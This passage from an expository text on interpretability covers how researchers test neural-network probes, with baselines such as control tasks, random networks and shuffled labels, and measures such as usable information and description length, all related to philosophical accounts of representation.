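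The choice of what to train a probe to detect also affects what counts as an error. Unlike mutual information, a linear probe classifies each photograph, so it can be wrong about a particular one. If a probe for dogs responds to a fox, the error may come from the activation or from where training placed the probe's boundary. A second probe, trained on the same activations to detect members of the dog family, would be correct if it responded to the fox. Both probes might be almost perfectly accurate on new photographs, but their accuracy would not show which probe's direction, if either, the later layers use.

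## Baselines and control tasks for probes

A probe learns from labelled examples, so a high score may reflect what the probe has learned as well as the information in the activations. Suppose a probe identifies nouns in new sentences with 97 per cent accuracy. The layer may hold part of speech in an easily readable form, or it may only make each word easy to recognise, while the probe has learned from its training labels that "dog" and "table" are nouns. Researchers try to separate these explanations by training the same kind of probe on random labels or on activations from an untrained network.

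### Random tags for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every distinct word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag. "Dog" might become an adverb, and it then counted as an adverb wherever it appeared. Such tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task and define

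selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A control task gives each word a random tag, which the word keeps every time it occurs. If every occurrence had its own random tag, no probe could predict the tags in new sentences, and the task would not measure how well a probe memorises words.

The experiments used ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that take context into account, and a version with ELMo's word vectors but untrained context layers.

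| Layer | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| First | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Second | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Second | One hidden layer | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |
| Untrained | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| Untrained | One hidden layer | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |

On the first layer, adding a hidden layer to the probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. The small gain on the real tags may therefore come from the probe's greater capacity. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy to 80.6% on the random tags and by only 0.1 points on the real ones.

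The two measures also rank ELMo's layers in opposite orders, with higher accuracy on the first layer and higher selectivity on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy is slightly higher on the first layer because words are easier to recognise there, but they leave open which layer better represents parts of speech.

In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the probe with a hidden layer often tagged singular names ending in "s", such as "Dataproducts", as plural. They suspect that the probe combined two features of the activation, that the word is a name and that it looks plural, to produce the plural tag. If so, the probe introduced the error, and the activation did not misrepresent the word.

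### The case for the best probe

Pimentel and colleagues reject the preference for selective probes. If T is the tag and R the activation, a probe's expected loss is

loss = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The last term measures how far the probe's probabilities q are from the true ones p, and it is never negative. It is smallest for the best probe, which therefore gives the best estimate of the information in the activation. On this view, a probe cannot learn to extract information that the activation doesn't contain, so "the probe learned the task" and "the activation encodes the answer" are not rival explanations.

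Control tasks have been criticised on two grounds. First, a control task gives each word one random tag wherever it appears, even an ambiguous word such as "love", so a lookup table does as well as any probe can. Second, selectivity (accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task) penalises probes for memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

Their alternative is a control function c, which removes everything from the activation except what the researcher considers trivial. For parts of speech, c replaces the activation with a vector that depends only on the word and not on its context. The gain is the information that this replacement loses:

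G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

Because c(R) is computed from R, the gain also equals I(T; R | c(R)), the information about T that the activation provides beyond c(R).

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for multilingual BERT in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part-of-speech tag was 3.61 bits. BERT's activations reduced it to 0.23 bits, and fastText, a set of ready-made word vectors, reduced it to 0.39, so BERT's gain over fastText was 0.16 bits. The estimated gain for tags was positive in only five languages and never exceeded 9 per cent of the original uncertainty. For grammatical relations, such as being the subject of a verb, it was positive in all eleven but reached only 12 per cent.

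The six negative estimates, including the one for Turkish, come from imperfect probes. Replacing the fastText control with randomly initialized word vectors raises the English gain from 0.16 to 0.41 bits and makes the gain positive for every language. Any set of vectors that gives each word its own vector contains the same information about the tag, so this difference reflects how easily probes learn from each kind of vector.

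Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the original distinction by rewriting the loss as H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q). The loss can be low because the activation is informative or because the probe fits well. Pimentel and colleagues are still right that a low loss guarantees information. But probes are commonly used to compare layers, and when one layer has a lower loss than another, either the mutual information or the KL term could explain the difference.

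Zhu and Rudzicz argue that control tasks and control functions are equivalent. If one measures selectivity by loss instead of accuracy, both methods estimate I(T; R) with an error of the same form, the probe's KL gap on the real task minus its KL gap on the control. With perfectly random controls, the two errors differ only by terms that don't depend on the activations.

The proof covers idealised controls that neither earlier paper used. Perfectly random labels would be independent of the activations, so no probe could predict them better than chance, but the linear probe on ELMo's first layer predicted 71.2 per cent of the random tags. FastText vectors are not independent of the real tags either. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because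 accuracy and loss versions of the same control correlate about as weakly, but it is too weak to expect the two methods to choose the same probe.

### What control accuracy measures

Hewitt and Liang argued that only the probe could learn a control task. But the probe has to recognise each word from its activation, and some activations make this easier than others. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this by resetting all of GPT-2's weights to random values. Accuracy on the control task's random tags fell from 69.6 to 45.7 per cent for a probe with a hidden layer, and from 48.8 to 35.8 per cent for a linear one. The probes and the task were the same, so the change in activations caused the drop. Control accuracy therefore measures how easily a particular probe can recognise words from the activations at a particular layer.

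A third method, compared with two probes, had GPT-2 name the tag itself after a learned prefix. It was the least selective of the three, with 74.5 per cent accuracy on random tags. But with a random network and the real tags, it barely beat always guessing the most common tag, while both probes did much better. It was therefore the worst of the three at avoiding learning the task by itself when judged by selectivity, but the best when judged by the random-network baseline.

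Some researchers still interpret control accuracy in the original way. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of vision-language models, attributes any above-chance score on a control task to the probe's capacity alone.

Selectivity can be negative. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find which word each word depends on grammatically, and compared this with a control task that randomly assigned each word to attach always to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3 on the real task and 93.0 on the control. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity throughout training for the length of these grammatical links and for a word's depth in the sentence structure, though it rises as training proceeds. Both properties depend on the whole sentence, so a rule about single words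 is easier to learn, and negative selectivity does not show that the activations lack the property.

If no test word appears in the training set, memorising words cannot help, and *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that a control task is then unnecessary. Unpredictable random labels are uninformative for a similar reason. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses a probe that combines activations from many positions to predict a reasoning model's final answer. The probe scores 88 per cent, against 28 with random labels, and the paper infers that it reads the answer out rather than computing it. But a probe that computed the answer would also fail this control, because random labels on the training questions don't help predict the labels on new ones.

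### Untrained networks

Testing the same probe on a network with random weights measures how much training adds to the score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. (In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found apparent responses.) The test resets the network 100 times, trains a probe on each version, and calculates

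p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / 101

Probes on every layer of BERT were much better than guessing at judging whether film reviews were favourable, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on random networks.

A probe's good score on an untrained network shows that the property was easy to decode before training, not that the trained network lacks it. Random layers often leave much of the information in their input easy to decode. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), the scores of linear probes for chemical properties differed by at most 0.036 between an untrained network and one trained to design molecules. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. Only the trained network could design good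 molecules that chemists could make, so training had changed something that the probes did not detect.

The result also depends on which weights the researcher resets. The untrained version of ELMo kept the original word vectors, so it tests only what training the context layers adds. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.1 on it, slightly higher than on the trained second layer. Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights to test what training the whole network adds, and a similar probe's score fell from 94.0 to 47.9. The two experiments also differ in other ways.

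*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a partial reset to study how Pythia-160M, a small language model, encodes the location of places. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing them through random layers reduced this to 38 per cent, while the trained model's final layers accounted for significantly more than that. Training those layers therefore made location easier to decode than random layers did, but much of the geographic information was already in the word vectors.

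### Chance similarity in wide networks

Comparisons between two networks, such as those behind the Platonic representation hypothesis, need a baseline as well. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some measures of similarity rise with size even when the activations are unrelated. Take two layers with dₓ and d_y units whose values are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Over n inputs, the expected sum of the squared covariances between their units is

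dₓ d_y / (n − 1)

The chance level of CKA, a common similarity score, grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the layer width and n is the number of inputs. This happens because each pair of units has a small accidental covariance, and wider layers have more pairs. Depth inflates the score further, because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. The number of possible matches rises from 144 for two 12-layer networks to 2,304 for two 48-layer networks.

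To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle which image goes with which caption, repeat the comparison many times, and count only similarity above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. A measure of how much each input's ten nearest neighbours overlap between two networks still had a correlation of about 0.85 with ability. Its chance level for n inputs is 10/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on width.

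Agreement about neighbours is much weaker than agreement about the whole arrangement of inputs. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) describe a hierarchy of kinds of alignment, with agreement about neighbours near the bottom and the convergence claimed by the Platonic hypothesis at the top.

Landau and Keren describe the result as a growth in accidental correlations between activations and target properties, but the proof concerns two sets of activations. Testing a probe on new inputs guards against accidental fits, but a similarity score has no separate test set, so it needs shuffling instead.

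### Controls for chain-of-thought states

Researchers now adapt controls to other shortcuts. For example, in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (November 2026) recorded activations while two language models wrote out their reasoning. They copied each activation into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" otherwise. Over 25 tasks, linear probes predicted these labels on new questions with an average AUC of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

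Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label, which a probe can predict only from position. The average AUC on this control was 0.62 for Llama and 0.60 for Qwen. The other control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so each position keeps its success rate but the labels no longer match the questions. The averages on this control were 0.55 and 0.53, and the real probe did better on every task with both models.

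Position therefore doesn't explain the result, but question difficulty might. If easy questions produce more recovering activations, a probe could succeed by recognising easy questions. Shuffling labels between questions removes that cue from the control, so the real probe would outperform the control even if it only recognised easy questions. Shuffling labels within each question's chain of reasoning would preserve the cue and show how much it contributes.

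*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses another variant of the control task for networks that track a changing state, such as whether a running count is odd or even. This variant swaps whole label sequences between inputs, which preserves how labels change over time. On the odd-or-even task, control probes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50 per cent, while the real probes were almost perfect.

### Evidence or content

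If the definition of representation required a positive gain, it could exclude information that a network represents and uses. The gain leaves out whatever the word alone supplies. For example, "the" is always an article, so context adds no information about its part of speech, and the gain for that word is zero. A network could still represent "the" as an article and use this to predict that a noun will follow.

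Selectivity is a worse candidate for the condition on content because it depends on the probe. For the same ELMo layer, it is 26.0 with one probe and 4.5 with another, but what the layer represents can't change when a researcher attaches a different probe. One could require the probe that best models what the rest of the network can read. The condition on content would then be that restriction on readers, and the control task would only help to check whether it was met.

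The random-network baseline is more relevant to theories that derive content from training. But training can give a state a function without making anything easier to decode. For example, average brightness is already linearly decodable from the pixels, and training might teach the kennel's network to use it to adjust for dark photographs. A brightness probe might still do no better on the trained network than on a random one.

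A probe's score counts as evidence of representation only if it beats the relevant baselines. Beating a baseline rules out one explanation of the score, such as that the probe memorised words or relied on position. It doesn't identify which activations are false, because the comparison is between average scores.

A probe's failure to beat a baseline is weak evidence that the activations lack the information. On one of Mehrafarin and Konstas's tasks, about causal judgements, the probe for Qwen had an AUC of 0.52, slightly below the control with one random label per position. They had labelled each activation by its effect on the answer when they copied it into another run of the same question. Nothing else differed between those runs, so the activations must have contained whatever made some answers right and others wrong, even though the probe did not detect it.

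## Usable information as a requirement

When a probe fails to find information, a different probe might still find it. Mutual information avoids this uncertainty by allowing any decoder, but by that measure an injective layer carries all the information in the input. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) instead specify which decoders are allowed, then measure how much information the best of them can extract. They call this predictive V-information, or usable information.

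### The definition

The set of allowed readers is the predictive family V. Each member f takes an activation h and assigns a probability to every possible value of the property Z. It can also predict Z without an activation, which the formulas write as ∅. The family might be all linear classifiers, or all networks with one hidden layer of 100 units. The predictive conditional entropy is the lowest average loss that members of the family can reach or approach:

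H_V(Z | h) = inf_{f ∈ V} E[ −log₂ f\[h\](Z) ]

H_V(Z | ∅) is the corresponding loss without the activation, and usable information is the difference:

I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z | ∅) − H_V(Z | h)

Xu and colleagues impose one condition on the family. If a member gives a set of probabilities for one input, some member must give those same probabilities for every input. A reader can therefore always ignore the activation, so usable information is never negative. It is zero if the activation and the property are independent.

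If the family contains every possible function, its best member gives the true probabilities, and usable information equals mutual information. Other familiar measures are also special cases. For example, for linear predictions of a number, with a suitable assumption about the errors, usable information is the proportion of variance explained (R²) multiplied by the variance of that number. Many published probe scores therefore already measured usable information for some family.

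Limiting the family to linear classifiers does not reduce the usable information in a single on-off unit. A linear probe's one weight and one constant are enough to give the right probability in each state, so the dog-and-fox unit's usable information about dogs equals its mutual information, 0.57 bits. The limit matters when a property depends on several components together.

### Two bits and a secret message

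Suppose a layer has two units, a and b, each of which is +1 or −1 at random, and the property is whether they differ. The two values together determine the property, so the mutual information between the activations and the property is 1 bit. A linear probe adds a constant to a weighted sum of a and b, then converts the result into a probability that the values differ.

| a | b | Do they differ? | Total |
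|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | Yes | w₁ − w₂ + c |
| −1 | +1 | Yes | −w₁ + w₂ + c |
| +1 | +1 | No | w₁ + w₂ + c |
| −1 | −1 | No | −w₁ − w₂ + c |

The average total is c both for the pairs that differ and for the pairs that match. Cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the total, so spreading the totals around their average can only increase the loss. The best linear probe therefore sets both weights to zero. Since the two answers are equally common, it also sets c to zero and always assigns each answer a probability of 50 per cent. Its loss is 1 bit, and the linear usable information is 0.

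Suppose the next layer keeps both units and adds a third, the product ab, which is −1 when the values differ and +1 when they match. A linear probe with a weight of −2 on the product gives the right answer a probability of 88 per cent, which yields 0.82 bits of usable information. A weight of −5 yields 0.99 bits, and larger weights get arbitrarily close to 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit in both layers. The colour of a disc in Othello-GPT depends on two facts in the same way, which is why linear probes for "black" and "white" did badly.

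Xu and colleagues describe such gains as violating the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains more carefully that the inequality applies to mutual information, which processing still cannot increase, and that a new feature only makes existing information more usable.

In *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020), Kleinman, Achille and colleagues trained networks on a task that requires combining two bits. Each input described a checkerboard of red and green squares and two targets, one red and one green. The network had to report whether the target matching the board's main colour was on the left or the right. Neither the main colour nor the arrangement of the targets alone determines the side. With a small neural network as the reader, the team found about 1 bit of usable information about the side in the last layer and almost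 none about the main colour, even though the network needed the colour to work out the side.

Xu and colleagues give the more extreme example of an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computation could compute the original text from the encrypted text and vice versa, so both have the same mutual information with the message's topic. For any ordinary language model, the usable information in the encrypted text is close to zero. In the two-bit example, the usable information is zero only for linear probes, and a probe with a hidden layer recovers everything, whereas no practical increase in the probe's size would overcome good encryption without the key.

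Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, extend this approach to whole datasets. A short seed determines the output of a pseudorandom number generator, yet an observer with limited computation cannot distinguish a good generator's output from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues separate the structure that such an observer can learn from a dataset, which they call epiplexity, from what the observer still cannot predict. Like usable information, epiplexity depends on the observer, and computation can create it.

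Usable information can also differ by direction. Multiplying two large primes is easy and factoring the result is hard, so the primes hold more usable information about their product than the product holds about them. Mutual information is symmetrical, which led to the odd result that causes represent their effects. Usable information doesn't remove that oddity, because prediction need not be easier in the direction of representation. For example, the dog-and-fox unit holds 0.57 bits of usable information about the presence of a dog, and the presence of a dog holds the same amount about the unit.

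### Estimates from finite data

To estimate usable information, a researcher trains one probe with the activations and another without them, and compares their losses on new inputs. Xu and colleagues also prove a limit on the error when both probes are fitted to N examples. If the logarithms of the probabilities stay between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the error is at most

4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

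R measures how flexible the family is, roughly by how well its losses can match random noise. The guarantee can be weak. For probes that never give a probability below 1 per cent, the second term alone is 1.1 bits for 1,000 images at 95 per cent confidence, more than the total uncertainty about "dog", 0.97 bits. For 100,000 images it is 0.11 bits. Typical errors should be smaller than this worst case. Mutual information is harder to estimate when activations have many dimensions. Xu and colleagues mention one estimator that cannot return more than the logarithm of the batch size, and another whose variance grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information.

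### What a layer adds to a baseline

To measure what a layer adds to the word vectors at the network's input, researchers usually subtract the vectors' probe score from the layer's. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that this can understate what the layer adds. A layer that encoded the part of speech only of ambiguous words such as "love" would score below the word vectors, because most words are unambiguous, even though it would supply the information the vectors lack.

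Their alternative gives the baseline u to both probes:

I_V(h → Z | u) = H_V(Z | u) − H_V(Z | u, h)

One probe takes the baseline followed by zeros as input, and the other takes the baseline followed by the activation. The layer's score measures only the information it adds to the baseline, so the score doesn't drop when the layer lacks information the baseline already contains.

Hewitt and colleagues used the conditional measure to revisit the two layers of ELMo. For parts of speech, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. The conditional measure gave 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the first layer's lead came from information already available in the word vectors. In RoBERTa, a later model, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the deeper layers, but the conditional measure showed that only the part available from the word vectors faded, while the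 part from context lasted much longer.

The conditional measure is less suitable as a condition on what a layer represents. Suppose the baseline holds bit a, the layer holds only bit b, and the probes can multiply their inputs. The layer alone has no usable information about whether the bits differ, but it has 1 bit given the baseline. The probe receives both bits, but later layers may receive only b, in which case they cannot compute whether the bits differ.

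### Scores for single inputs

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define a pointwise version for one input with its correct label z:

PVI(h → z) = log₂ g′\[h\](z) − log₂ g\[∅\](z)

Here g′ is the family's best predictor with the activation, and g is its best predictor without it. The usable information is the average score over all inputs, but individual scores can be negative. A negative score means that g gave the correct label a higher probability than g′ did.

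| Image | Number | Correct label | PVI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, unit active | 380 | Dog | 1.08 |
| Dog, unit inactive | 20 | Dog | −3.46 |
| Other, unit active | 70 | Not a dog | −1.95 |
| Other, unit inactive | 530 | Not a dog | 0.68 |

The scores average 0.57 bits, as expected. The individual scores, unlike the average, identify the 90 images on which the unit is misleading about dogs, including the 60 foxes that activate it.

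Ethayarajh and colleagues developed the score to find difficult examples in datasets, and they trained whole language models on text instead of probing activations. Some of the lowest-scoring sentences were mislabelled. For example, one of the hardest sentences in a collection of grammaticality judgements was "Cynthia chewed", which was labelled unacceptable. A negative score shows that the prediction and the label don't match, and either may be wrong. The score also depends on the rest of the dataset, so "That was great!" can receive different scores as a film review and as a restaurant review.

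### Comparing layers and networks

In *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020) use the measure to revise the information bottleneck. They imagine a game in which Alice chooses a task and a predictive family, and Bob trains a network to supply her with activations. Under the original bottleneck, Bob would keep information about the labels and discard the rest. But mutual information is the same for tangled and untangled activations, so Alice might not be able to read what he kept. In the revised version, Bob maximises the usable information about the labels and minimises the usable information about arbitrary distinctions between inputs with the same label.

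If Alice's classifiers cannot tell one dog from another, any classifier that labels the training dogs correctly will also label new dogs correctly. Dubois and colleagues prove a version of this result. Across 562 networks, they also found a strong correlation between doing well on new data and having hidden activations that made inputs with the same label hard for classifiers to distinguish.

This suggests a way to revise Dretske's account of classification. Dretske held that a system classifies something as a dog only when it discards the more specific information, and an injective layer discards none. If only usable information counted, a layer could classify something as a dog even if it kept the dog's pose in a form that no permitted reader could extract. The content would no longer have to be the entire input. But whether the layer had classified anything would depend on which readers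 were permitted.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) applies the measure to comparisons between networks. It defines the similarity of two layers by how much of the variation in each layer's activations a reader can reconstruct from the other's, taking the lower of the two figures. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image classifiers, similarity was lowest when the reader could only rotate or reflect the activations, higher when it could also rescale them uniformly, and highest when it could apply any linear map and add a constant. Two layers that differ for a limited reader can therefore be almost identical for a more flexible one.

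Standard similarity scores also involve a choice of reader, though researchers rarely state it. In fully connected networks, CKA closely matched the scores of the reader that could rotate and rescale (R² = 0.94). Someone who uses CKA to argue that two networks share a representation is in effect assuming a reader of roughly this kind.

Almudévar and Ortega also tested whether one layer could replace another on a task. They trained a small map from the first layer to the second and ran the rest of the second layer's network on the result. This often worked even when the layers were poor at reconstructing each other, because they could share the information the task needed and differ in everything else.

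### Who chooses the readers?

Researchers measuring usable information can choose any predictive family as long as they state it. Xu and colleagues consider their explicit assumptions an advantage. Hewitt and colleagues treat the family as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property, and deliberately avoid naming a correct one. Almudévar and Ortega call the choice a "crucial design freedom". These papers offer ways to measure what a reader can predict, not theories of content.

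A philosophical proposal built on them could go further and hold that an activation represents a property only if a suitable reader can extract enough information about that property. A free choice of reader would then be a serious problem. For a researcher with a non-linear probe, the layer with two bits would represent whether the bits differ, but for a colleague studying the same network with a linear probe, it would not.

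Even requiring a reader to be "linear" doesn't settle which family to use, because more than one family reads a weighted sum. Suppose a reader compares a weighted sum with a threshold and may assign any probability on each side. It can separate the pair (+1, +1) from the other three. The bits certainly match on that side, and they differ in two of the three cases on the other. The remaining uncertainty about whether the bits match is 0.69 bits, so this reader extracts 0.31 bits, whereas the ordinary linear probe extracts none.

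*Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that there are few principled ways to decide how powerful a probe should be, and ties the choice to the research's goals. This is sensible for experimenters, but what a state represents shouldn't depend on why somebody is studying it.

The network's own ability to read its activations is a better candidate. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), a system must be able to exploit the information a state carries, meaning that its behaviour towards a thing can depend on the state in a way relevant to the state's content. Someone who can use a map of Toronto to find their way can exploit its information about the streets, but someone who could only use it to soak up spilled milk could not. Similarly, Baker and colleagues suggest that a retina might represent objects for the person whose brain can decode its signals but not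 for an outsider, just as an encrypted file represents its contents only to someone with the key and the means to decrypt it.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, turn this idea into a rule for designing probes. To find out how much information a component of a network could extract, they build a probe with exactly the same form as the component. They apply this to the attention head, the part of a transformer that sets how much each word draws on each of the others. Their probe uses the attention formula with newly trained weights to predict which words depend grammatically on which others. On English sentences, it extracted up to 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits from BERT. A more restricted probe, which had to treat each pair of words symmetrically, extracted only 23 bits.

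The rule makes the choice of family less arbitrary, but the result still shows only what a component of that form could do. When Pimentel and colleagues used BERT's own attention weights instead of training new ones, no single head came close to producing a grammatical tree.

Restricting the family further, to the network's later layers exactly as they are, brings back the problem with mutual information. The remaining layers produce the same output whether they start from the first layer's activation or the tenth's, so under this restriction the usable information about dogs is the same at every layer.

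Suppose a layer's readers are all the functions that the later layers could compute if their weights were free to vary. The first layer's readers can then extract anything the second layer's readers can, because they can reproduce the second layer and continue from there. Usable information therefore can't increase with depth, just as mutual information can't under the data-processing inequality. Computation creates usable information only if the set of allowed readers stays the same while the activations change.

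The obvious choice of fixed reader is a single further step of the network, and this is the standard argument for using linear probes. It gives the desired result that the kennel network's last layer represents dogs and its input pixels do not. But later layers may use information that takes two steps to extract, so anyone who requires representations to carry usable information has to explain why the reader is limited to one step.

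### How much is enough?

The only obvious threshold for usable information is zero, and it excludes very little. Requiring more than zero prevents a layer from counting as representing something merely because it preserves its input, as in the two-bit example, but it doesn't exclude information that comes from correlations in the world. The dog-and-fox unit still has 0.06 bits about grass. A layer with random weights will usually also have a little linear usable information about dogs.

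In three language datasets, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that models began to make wrong predictions at a pointwise score of about 0.5 bits. Such a threshold marks where a prediction changes, not where representation begins, and it depends on how common each label is. When a correct label receives a probability of one half, its score is log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.333), or 0.58 bits, if there are three equally common labels, and 0 if there are two. In the dog-and-fox example, the same probability gives a score of 0.32 bits for dogs and −0.26 for everything else.

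Another option is to measure usable information as a share of what is available. Pimentel and colleagues' attention probe extracted 90 per cent of the estimated information about grammar from BERT's best layer, and much less from an untrained network. Garg found that shares were also more stable than raw scores when the data changed, using small transformers that combined the results of several scientific studies. To weight the studies properly, the transformers had to infer how much the true effects varied between studies, which was not given in the input.

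Garg then changed the data so that random error hid more of this variation. The probe's R² for the variation fell from 0.64 to 0.34, and the conditional measure also roughly halved. But the best possible score from the full input fell too, from 0.76 to 0.40, so the probe recovered 84 per cent of what was available before the change and 85 per cent afterwards. A cut-off at an R² of 0.5 would have implied that the transformers had stopped representing the variation, when the data had only become less informative about it.

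A share allows fairer comparisons, but it still needs a cut-off, and neither 84 nor 90 per cent is a natural one. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) describes neuroscientists' criteria for representation as graded, but a graded criterion doesn't determine whether an activation misrepresents a particular fox.

### Usable "dog" and usable "dog or fox"

The limit on readers does exclude some disjunctive contents. If a unit's value is very high for dogs, very low for car bonnets and near zero for everything else, a linear reader can use it to detect dogs or to detect bonnets, but not to detect "dog or car bonnet". However, the disjunctions that cause trouble for theories of content usually join things that a network confuses because they look alike, such as dogs and foxes. Inputs that look alike tend to produce similar activations, so "dog or fox" is easy to read.

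For the dog-and-fox unit, the linear usable information is 0.57 bits for "dog" and 0.66 bits for "dog or fox", the same as the mutual information. The disjunction scores higher even without detection errors. Suppose a layer has one direction that perfectly detects dogs and another that perfectly detects foxes. A linear reader can use the first for "dog" and the sum of both for "dog or fox", extracting 0.97 bits and 1 bit respectively. In each case, that is 100 per cent of the uncertainty.

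The pointwise score singled out the foxes that activate the unit only because the labels were "dog" and "not a dog". With the labels "dog or fox" and "neither", the same activation for the same fox scores +0.97 bits instead of −1.95. The score measures how well an activation supports a label that somebody has already chosen, so it can't determine whether that label gives the activation's content.

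Baker and colleagues suggest that the limit on readers can itself allow for misrepresentation. Suppose a brain area responds differently to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces, but no flat boundary completely separates the two sets of responses. The best linear reader will classify some outlets as faces, and one might count those responses as misrepresentations, even though a more powerful reader would classify them correctly. This approach produces errors on particular occasions and explains them by the format of the information.

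In the two-bit example, such errors depend on which of several equally accurate readers is chosen. A reader with a single threshold can classify three of the four pairs correctly. Four thresholds achieve this best score, and each is wrong about a different pair. For example, the one that separates (+1, +1) from the rest is wrong about (−1, −1). To say which pair the network misrepresents, one would have to know which threshold its next layer applies.

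## Description length as a requirement

Usable information depends on which probes are permitted, and any particular limit is hard to justify. An alternative is to permit any probe but count the bits needed to describe it. Under this proposal, a property is more plainly present in a layer's activations when fewer total bits are needed to send the probe and the property's labels to someone who already has the activations. If a layer holds a property only in scrambled form, the total is large because recovering the property requires a complicated probe.

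The idea comes from minimum description length, a principle that Jorma Rissanen introduced into statistics in 1978. It favours the model that gives the shortest total description of the data and the model. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, applied it to probes. They imagine that Alice has a set of activations and their labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice has to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

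### Three codes

The simplest way to encode the labels is a uniform code, which ignores the activations and takes n log₂ K bits for n labels of K possible kinds. Voita and Titov use this code as their reference.

If Alice and Bob shared a trained probe p, Alice could send each label z in −log₂ p(z | h) bits, and the total would equal the probe's cross-entropy loss summed over the dataset. But Bob doesn't have the probe, and Alice can convey it in two ways.

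In the variational code, she sends the probe's weights explicitly. She and Bob agree in advance on a prior α, a probability distribution over possible weights. Alice then chooses a second distribution β, which is narrow for weights that have to be exact and broad for those that don't. The total length is

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β [ Σ log₂ p_θ(zᵢ | hᵢ) ]

The first term is the number of bits Alice needs to describe the probe, and weights that she can leave imprecise take few bits. The second is the average number of bits she needs to describe the labels given the probe.

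In the online code, Alice never sends the weights. She and Bob agree on an untrained probe, a random seed and a training method. She sends a first block of labels with the uniform code, and both of them train the same probe on that block. She uses this probe to encode the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. If the blocks end at the labels numbered t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the length is

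L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

where θᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels and i runs from 1 to S − 1. The code is short if the probe learns the labels from few examples.

### An online code by hand

Suppose a unit is active only for dogs, and Alice wants to send the labels "dog" and "not a dog" for 16 images, in blocks. Half the images in each block are dogs. The probe keeps a separate count for each state of the unit. After m images in that state, k of them dogs, it assigns the next one a probability of (k + 1)/(m + 2) of being a dog. The middle column shows the code length for each block.

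| Images | Bits, unit active only for dogs | Bits, unit unrelated to dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (uniform code) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3–4 | 1.17 | 3.17 |
| 5–8 | 1.66 | 4.00 |
| 9–16 | 2.10 | 8.00 |
| Total | 6.93 | 17.17 |

After the first two images, the probe gives each correct label a probability of 2/3, so the next two labels take 2 × log₂(3/2) = 1.17 bits. The probability then rises to 3/4 and then to 5/6. The total is well under the 16 bits of the uniform code.

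In the right-hand column, the unit is unrelated to dogs. The first two images suggest a link by coincidence, the next two contradict it, and from then on the probe assigns each label a probability of one half. Because Alice and Bob relied on that coincidence, their code is longer than the uniform code.

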